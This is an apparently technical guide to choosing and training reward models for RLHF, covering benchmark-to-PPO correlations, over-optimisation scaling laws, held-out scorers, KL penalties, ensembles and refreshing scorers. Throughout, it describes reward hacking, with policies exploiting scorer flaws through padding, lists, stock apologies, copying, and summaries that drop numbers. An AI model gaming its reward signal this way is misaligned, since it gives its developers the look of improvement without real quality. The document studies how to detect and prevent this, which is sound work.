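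The factuality score was the best single predictor. The mathematics score was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and code, so a project with a narrow task should look at the score for the matching domain instead of the average. The focus and ties scores were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly required those skills.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models, all of which shared the policy's tokeniser, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table shows eight of the runs. "Both" means the Tulu and Skywork preference pairs together, and the last column is the policy's average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before PPO.

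| Scorer's starting model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, one pass | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
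| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models came from the Tulu line and were trained on correctly labeled data with the same kinds of prompts that PPO used. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Across the nine, the benchmark score has a correlation of about 0.7 with the best-of-16 result, though much of that is due to the weakest model. Its correlation with the PPO result is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine runs.

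Reward models trained on flipped labels show that low accuracy hurts the policy. The worst one reduced the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, further improvement in the reward model made no visible difference to PPO results.

Part of that plateau may arise because Malik and colleagues report each run's best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings. If a reward model misled the policy late in training, the reported result would not show it, so the differences between reward models might be larger for a team that used the final checkpoint.

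The mismatched reward models produced much worse policies with PPO. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but their PPO policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Two Tulu reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, led to policy scores of 57.0 and 58.5. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty with the mismatched reward models.

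The effect of the starting model is surprising, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Poor accuracy on the policy's answers probably does not explain the effect, at least at the start of PPO, because the Llama scorers were the best at choosing among the 16 answers in the best-of-N test, which came from the same model that PPO started from. The scorers might have misjudged the new kinds of answers that the policy wrote as it changed, or given its answers scores that were too close together. Malik and colleagues did not measure either.

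They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than downloading the model itself. For a small team, that means starting the reward model from the policy's own supervised checkpoint and training it, perhaps with LoRA, on preference pairs whose prompts resemble those used in reinforcement learning.

### Other tests of the link

Malik and colleagues point out that Ivison and colleagues had reported a similar plateau in 2024, with reward models of different benchmark accuracy giving similar results in PPO.

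Studies from 2026 generally found that benchmark scores poorly predict the results of policy training. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether scorers could recognise what a particular user wanted, then used six of the scorers for best-of-16 and PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

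Ma and colleagues call the link strong because two older personalised benchmarks did worse. But a random ordering of six scorers would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The low figure for best-of-16 is also not strong evidence against Malik and colleagues' 0.87, because that came from 113 models with a much wider range of quality.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

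The two judges differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared their written reasons with reference explanations. Among correct verdicts on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match in 37% of cases for RRM-32B and 20% for Qwen3-14B. Bad reasoning is a plausible explanation because a policy can learn to produce bullet points without becoming more comforting. But Qwen3-14B also came from the same model family as the policy, so comparing these two judges can't separate the effect of bad reasoning from that of the mismatch Malik and colleagues found.

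A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons to check. The closest substitute is to test it on pairs in which the worse answer has the surface features a biased model would favor, such as the padded and shortened answers used to detect length bias.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how different errors affect policy gradient training. In the simplest case, an answer's logit changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r})$, as in the three-answer example, which explains why some errors are harmless.

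A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. It also does little damage if it is below the policy's average score at the start of training, because the answer won't gain probability. The exception is the best answer, which the policy won't learn unless it gets a high score. Many pairs in a public benchmark may include answers that a given policy would never write, so errors on those pairs are little help in predicting how training will go.

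Some errors in the reward model can even help the policy improve. Suppose the policy writes a good answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average true reward is then 0.255.

| Answer | Probability | Change in logit with true rewards | Change if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
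| Mediocre | 49% | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| Bad | 50% | −0.128 | −0.005 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows 16 times as fast as the good one's because the policy samples it so often. The policy can then settle on the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there arbitrarily long. If the scorer mistakenly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average reward rises more slowly at first, but only the good answer becomes more likely.

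Adding such errors on purpose would require knowing which answers are mediocre, so the result is mainly useful for evaluation. Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures typically predicted the results of policy training better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

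### Where the results conflict

In Malik and colleagues' matched PPO runs, policy quality stayed level as the reward model's benchmark score rose, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' claim that moderate accuracy is best. Malik and colleagues' evidence is better because they used much larger models and judged policies on tests instead of with weak reward models. A team therefore has no reason to stop training a reward model early just to keep its accuracy moderate.

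The results on mismatched scorers also differ. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, scorers from the Gemma and Llama families raised the gold reward of Pythia policies, while Malik and colleagues' Llama scorers barely improved a closely related policy. These outcomes are not directly comparable, because Razin and colleagues measured the score from another reward model and Malik and colleagues measured performance on nine tests. The small encoder PrefBERT also worked without coming from the policy's line, but it was given reference answers. It is still unknown whether an encoder without reference answers suffers from the mismatch.

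*RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the robot policy trained with it. This seems to contradict the other findings but is compatible with Razin and colleagues' theory, because *RoboReward* measures accuracy by the average error in predicted reward, not by whether the ranking is correct. A reward model that compressed its scores into a narrow range would do worse on that measure.

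In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) recommend steering training toward regions where the gradient is small. They derive a connection between flatter regions and a more accurate reward model, and they found that gradient size and the reward model's accuracy were correlated during training. Their recommendation is compatible with Razin and colleagues' advice because their theory concerns the region where training ends, while Razin and colleagues' bound concerns the start, and a policy can benefit from large gradients early on and a flat region later.

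The different results for best-of-N and policy gradients are compatible. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among finished answers but among the worst for training the policy.

### Choosing between two scorers

For best-of-N, the earlier test on the policy's own answers is the right way to compare scorers. For policy training, it also helps to know what share of the variation in each scorer's scores lies within prompts. This share is the average variance within a prompt divided by the variance over all the answers. Razin and colleagues' method uses ten answers to each of 500 prompts and no labels. If the answers average 512 tokens, ModernBERT-base would score all 5,000 in under 20 seconds on an RTX 4090.

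A high share of variation within prompts is not enough by itself, because random scores would also vary almost entirely within prompts. A strong length bias could raise the share too. Comparing shares is useful only between scorers with similar on-policy accuracy and bias test results.

The most direct test is to train a policy briefly with each scorer, then have people or a strong judge compare the resulting policies on held-out prompts without knowing which scorer trained each one. One epoch in Razin and colleagues' experiment used about 8,300 answers. By the earlier operation count, training an 8-billion-parameter policy on that many answers of 512 tokens each takes around 50 minutes on an A100, though it takes considerably longer in practice because generation is slow. A rising reward from the scorer used in training doesn't show that the policy is improving, since that reward rose just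 as steadily in the run where Lai and colleagues' policy collapsed.

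## How far to optimise against a weak reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when the policy's reward score keeps rising but the quality of its answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. This usually happens sooner with a weak reward model than with a strong one. A team using a weak reward model therefore has to decide how far to optimise the policy, and needs a way to detect over-optimisation.

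### Why a high score selects for errors

Think of an answer's score as its true quality plus an error. An answer can come top of a large sample because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the winner usually owes something to both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, an answer with score $\hat r$ has an expected true quality of

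$$\hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If a reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, then on average half of a high score's distance above the mean is error. Such a reward model would rank 75% of pairs correctly, which is better than many small ones do. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would on average score 2.5 above the mean but be only 1.25 above it in quality. For a reward model with 65% accuracy, error would make up about four-fifths of that distance.

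Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of optimisation but don't make it harmful, because expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the scorer becomes less accurate as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length bias, where the policy writes answers longer than any in the training data and the score keeps rising even though the extra words no longer help.

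One of their samples shows how this looks for a single prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a tiny reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado and scored it almost four times as high. A much larger model, standing in for human judgement, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. (It also gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes, so the stand-in has errors of its own.)

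### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty.

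With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it stops rising. Both constants depend on the scorer and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with N = 60,000.

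For best-of-N, the usual formula for the KL divergence (strictly an upper limit) is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-16 thus gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, and best-of-500 gives 5.2. With invented constants of $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ = 2, or 4 nats, which is about best-of-150. The gain is 1 at that point and falls to zero by 16 nats. A better reward model with half the $b$ would peak at 16 nats with a gain of 2, but reaching 16 nats takes more than 20 million answers per prompt. With a good reward model, then, best-of-N usually needs too many answers to be practical before it starts to lower the gold reward.

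In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with reward model size, so larger reward models gave about the same early progress and a later peak.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over a small dataset were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3 models, and heads on newer frozen networks have learned from a few hundred labels, so it is best treated as a warning about very small datasets. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through greater size or more data.

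A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, though. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, because each update starts from the last policy and many changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward. A limit of 4 nats found with best-of-N therefore can't be carried over to PPO.

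### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its start. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

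The theory behind it is a stripped-down selection problem. Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. Someone compares $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a policy then uses the results to pick a relevant answer. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy can't exceed

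$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts from the fact that the starting policy picks answers without regard to reward, so the reward of its pick is normal around $\mu$. A standard inequality says that the average of any quantity $f$ under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution, plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the second. Setting $f = t(r-\mu)$ for any positive number $t$ gives

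$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2 s^2}{2}$$

The last term appears because $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ has mean $e^{t^2s^2/2}$ when $r$ is normal. Dividing by $t$ gives a bound on $\Delta$ that is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it becomes $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from data comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at $\mu$. At best, a policy finds the best of the answers that are both compared and relevant, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. The highest of $m$ normal draws is on average no more than $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm is there because the policy can also choose an average answer.

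Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this upper bound by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers once and picking the relevant answer that wins most often. When $M$ and $K$ are large, its gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the bound, even if label noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

The bound on $K$ is fairly tight for ordinary best-of-N. A perfect scorer picking the best of 16 answers would gain 1.77 standard deviations, against a limit of 1.92. With 500 answers, it would gain 3.04, against a limit of 3.23. Generating 31 times as many answers therefore increases the gain by 72% with a perfect scorer, and by less with a weak one.

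The theory is harder to turn into a KL budget, because nobody knows $p$, which measures how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, for a real dataset. For 600 comparisons, the logarithm would be 7.1 nats if $p$ were 1 and 0.8 if $p$ were 0.001. Once the data is plentiful, the extra KL that more comparisons justify hardly depends on $p$. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most log 10, or 2.3, more nats.

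The theory also explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its ideal scorer rates each answer by its expected reward given the labels, and optimising harder against it never makes the answers worse on average. This isn't guaranteed for a trained network scoring text unlike its training data.

### The test with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula involving $M$. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and Qwen3 networks with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. An instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt.

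They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward, and fitted the peak gains of ten proxies to

$$c_0 + c_1\sqrt{\log M}$$

With error-free labels, the curve explained 99% of the variation for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the largest. With a third of the labels flipped, it still explained 95% or 96% for the two smaller proxies. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse, explaining 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

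Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the square-root curve. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square-root curve, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square-root curve fitted the two larger proxies better when the labels were error-free. The choice hardly matters for planning a budget, because both curves imply that each doubling of the data adds a similar amount.

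Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Gold reward would rise by the same percentage only if $c_0$ were zero. If $c_0$ were −2 times $c_1$, gold reward would nearly triple, from 0.53 to 1.55 times $c_1$, and if $c_0$ were +2 times $c_1$, it would rise by 23%. Whatever the value of $c_0$, on this curve the first doubling, from 600 to 1,200, adds 13% of the total increase, and the last, from 150,000 to 300,000, adds 10% but takes 250 times as many labels.

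Several features of the experiment make it an uncertain guide to a real project:

- A model supplied all the preferences. People may disagree in ways that the simulated noise doesn't copy.
- No policy was in training. Aouad and colleagues selected among stored answers or reweighted them, so the policy never learned to write anything new.
- They read each peak off the gold reward, which a real team can't see.
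- They added data by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. Their smallest dataset therefore covers two prompts, while a team with 600 labels would normally spread them over hundreds.

More prompts, rather than more comparisons, could therefore explain part of the slow growth. The fits also don't test the predicted KL budget, the figure a team would most want.

### Stopping on a held-out scorer

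The most direct protection against over-optimisation is to stop training when output quality stops improving, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. Human ratings are the best measure, and a second scoring model is a cheaper alternative.

The second scorer needs to differ from the first in more than its random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but two from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

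Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the same answers, which models from other runs scored much lower. Shared preference data also hides problems. Scores from a larger T5 trained on the same preferences as the reward models showed a smaller decline under PPO than scores from PaLM 2, a general model not trained on that data. A held-out scorer should therefore start from a different pretrained network and, if possible, be trained on different labels.

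For best-of-N, one batch of stored answers is enough to draw the whole curve. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the method, which goes back to OpenAI's WebGPT project. Sort $T$ answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random draw of $n$ of them, the answer in position $i$ is the winner with probability

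$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{T}{n}$$

With four answers and $n$ = 2, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The expected held-out score of best-of-2 is the sum of each probability times the corresponding held-out score. The same stored scores can be reused for every other $n$. If the curve has levelled off by $n$ = 16, there is no reason to generate more answers.

Stored answers can also give a rough forecast for reinforcement learning. Weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, approximates the policy that maximises the penalised reward. Aouad and colleagues used such weights alongside best-of-N. The forecast covers only answers the starting policy already produces, so it will miss any trick the policy learns during training.

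During policy training, the team has to save checkpoints and score each one on the same held-out prompts. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this for companies that run many training jobs, and stops a job when its scores show over-optimisation. In simulation, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it raised false alarms on 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping at a fixed point in training gave a far higher rate of false alarms. Nobody has yet tested EvalStop on real training runs.

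### A KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but Gao and colleagues found no other benefit. In their PPO runs, the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, not on whether a penalty had slowed it down. A penalised run settled at an earlier point on the same curve, so the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

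Coste and colleagues measured how much gold reward is lost when a KL penalty is the only protection against over-optimisation. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and flipped a quarter of the labels. With a single 44-million-parameter reward model, PPO needed a penalty of $\beta$ = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and a penalty that strong reduced the gold reward considerably. InstructGPT used 0.02. Neither number transfers directly to another project, because the right penalty depends on the scale of the scores.

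A light penalty is still worth having. It needs no labels and little computation beyond the frozen copy of the policy, and it guards against sudden collapse between checkpoints. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that optimising less hard doesn't fix an unreliable reward signal. If the reward model gives padded answers higher scores from the first step, a penalty only slows the policy's move towards padding.

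### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the pairs. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows the difference, with a multiple of 0.5:

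| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

One scorer wildly overrates answer B. The mean lets that scorer decide, while the other two rules choose A.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either cautious rule, but they did see it with the mean when labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single scorer when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These gains are at N = 12,500, where gold reward with a single scorer had already passed its peak, so a team that stops at a sensible N should expect a smaller gain.

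In PPO, the cautious rules for combining an ensemble's scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. When they used best-of-N to choose summaries, an automatic judge preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining. Under PPO, though, quality often fell as training continued, even with some ensembles. The study used only automatic judges, so these figures don't show what people would have preferred.

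Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can't flag a mistake they all make, and the reported failures were of this kind. Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half their answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims to get wrong.

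Each member of an ensemble has its own arbitrary zero point, so if one scores every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the rest do, its score is never the minimum for that prompt. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty, like the one in TRL, that pulls the average score toward zero. With several answers per prompt, subtracting each member's average for that prompt from its scores before combining them should also work.

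Full ensembles need a lot of memory and compute when the scorer is large. The weights of five 8-billion-parameter decoders take up about 80 gigabytes. Those of five copies of DeBERTa-v3-base take up 2 gigabytes, and running all five takes about a nineteenth of the operations of a single 8-billion-parameter decoder. A small team can also get variety in pretraining, without doing any pretraining itself, by combining public networks from different families, such as DeBERTa, ModernBERT and a small Qwen3. Eisenstein and colleagues' results make this look promising, though their networks differed only in random seed and none of these studies mixed families.

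Another way to save compute is to share one network among several scoring heads. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three complete reward models. Under PPO, the two ensembles reached a similar gold reward, and both avoided the decline that a single scorer caused. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Unlike linear heads, which only weigh the same vector differently, adapters can change what the network extracts from a text.

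The ensemble that needs the least compute works on stored embeddings from a frozen network. Sun and colleagues averaged ten small scorers and found significant improvements over single ones. The benefit shrank when only about 5% of the labels were wrong, and boosted trees generally gained more than small neural networks. Each scorer trains in seconds, so there is little reason not to use ten, but all ten miss whatever the embedding leaves out.

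A single scorer can also provide an uncertainty estimate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that ensembles use too much memory and computation, and instead uses the scorer's last-layer embeddings to judge how closely a new answer resembles the training data. This can help with the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues describe, because an answer can be far from the training data even when all the scorers give it similar scores. It can't help with a bias that runs through the training data.

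### Refreshing the scorer during training

All of these remedies leave the scorer fixed while the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. Collecting new comparisons partway through addresses that directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and each starts with a fresh scorer, the gold reward becomes

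$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, the single-round gain equals $b\,d$, so $k$ rounds give $1 + \log k$ times as much. Two rounds would give 69% more and four 139% more. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that the distances add up and that the constants stay the same in every round. For the constants to stay the same, each new reward model must be as good on the current policy's answers as the first was on the original ones, which probably means buying a similar number of labels each time.

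Training takes little compute if only a small part of the reward model is updated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also avoids the need for new labels. Its method, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer vectors into the reward model through a small attention module. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair and trains only the attention module and the scoring head on these pairs. A second loss term spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt, because these scores tend to bunch together late in training.

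The paper also includes a simpler version that updates only the scoring head, without using the policy's vectors. The table shows win rates for GRPO, adjusted for length in the dialogue columns. The dialogue scorer was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
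| Scoring head updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the head helped slightly on dialogue but clearly hurt on summaries, probably because the reward model labelled its own training pairs. In one example from the paper, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. If such a model labels its own training pairs, it marks the apologetic answer as better each time, and the update reinforces the mistake.

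R2M did better on all three, but it depends on more than a new head, and its experiments used only decoders of at least 2.8 billion parameters. Someone with a small encoder would be better off paying for a few hundred human comparisons of the current policy's answers and refitting the head on those together with the old pairs. Refitting takes minutes on stored embeddings. No experiment here measures how much this would help.

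### What over-optimisation looks like

You can usually detect over-optimisation by reading the model's answers, but not from the training curve. The answers get longer, settle into one format, or repeat certain phrases, such as the same opening compliment or an unnecessary apology. In the summarisation experiments, the sign was copying from the source.

Simple counts reveal most of this. At each checkpoint, a script can record the average length, the share of answers that contain a list, the share that begin with the same five words, and the longest passage copied from the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues compared such counts with those for the preferred and rejected answers in the training data, which are a better reference than the starting policy. If labelers preferred slightly longer answers, a slight increase in length is consistent with their preferences, but a rise to twice the length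 of any answer they preferred is not.

Switching to DPO doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse, so a policy can still exploit other biases after a known one is corrected.

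The decisive sign of over-optimisation is a reward model score that rises while human preference stays flat or falls. Human raters should compare the newest checkpoint with an earlier trained one as well as with the starting policy, because a policy that has declined from its best may still comfortably beat the starting policy. Two hundred comparisons are enough to detect a serious decline but not a slow one. If the score has risen, the answers have grown longer and raters have no clear preference between the two checkpoints, the earlier one is the safer choice. The money for further training is then better spent on labelling the new answers.
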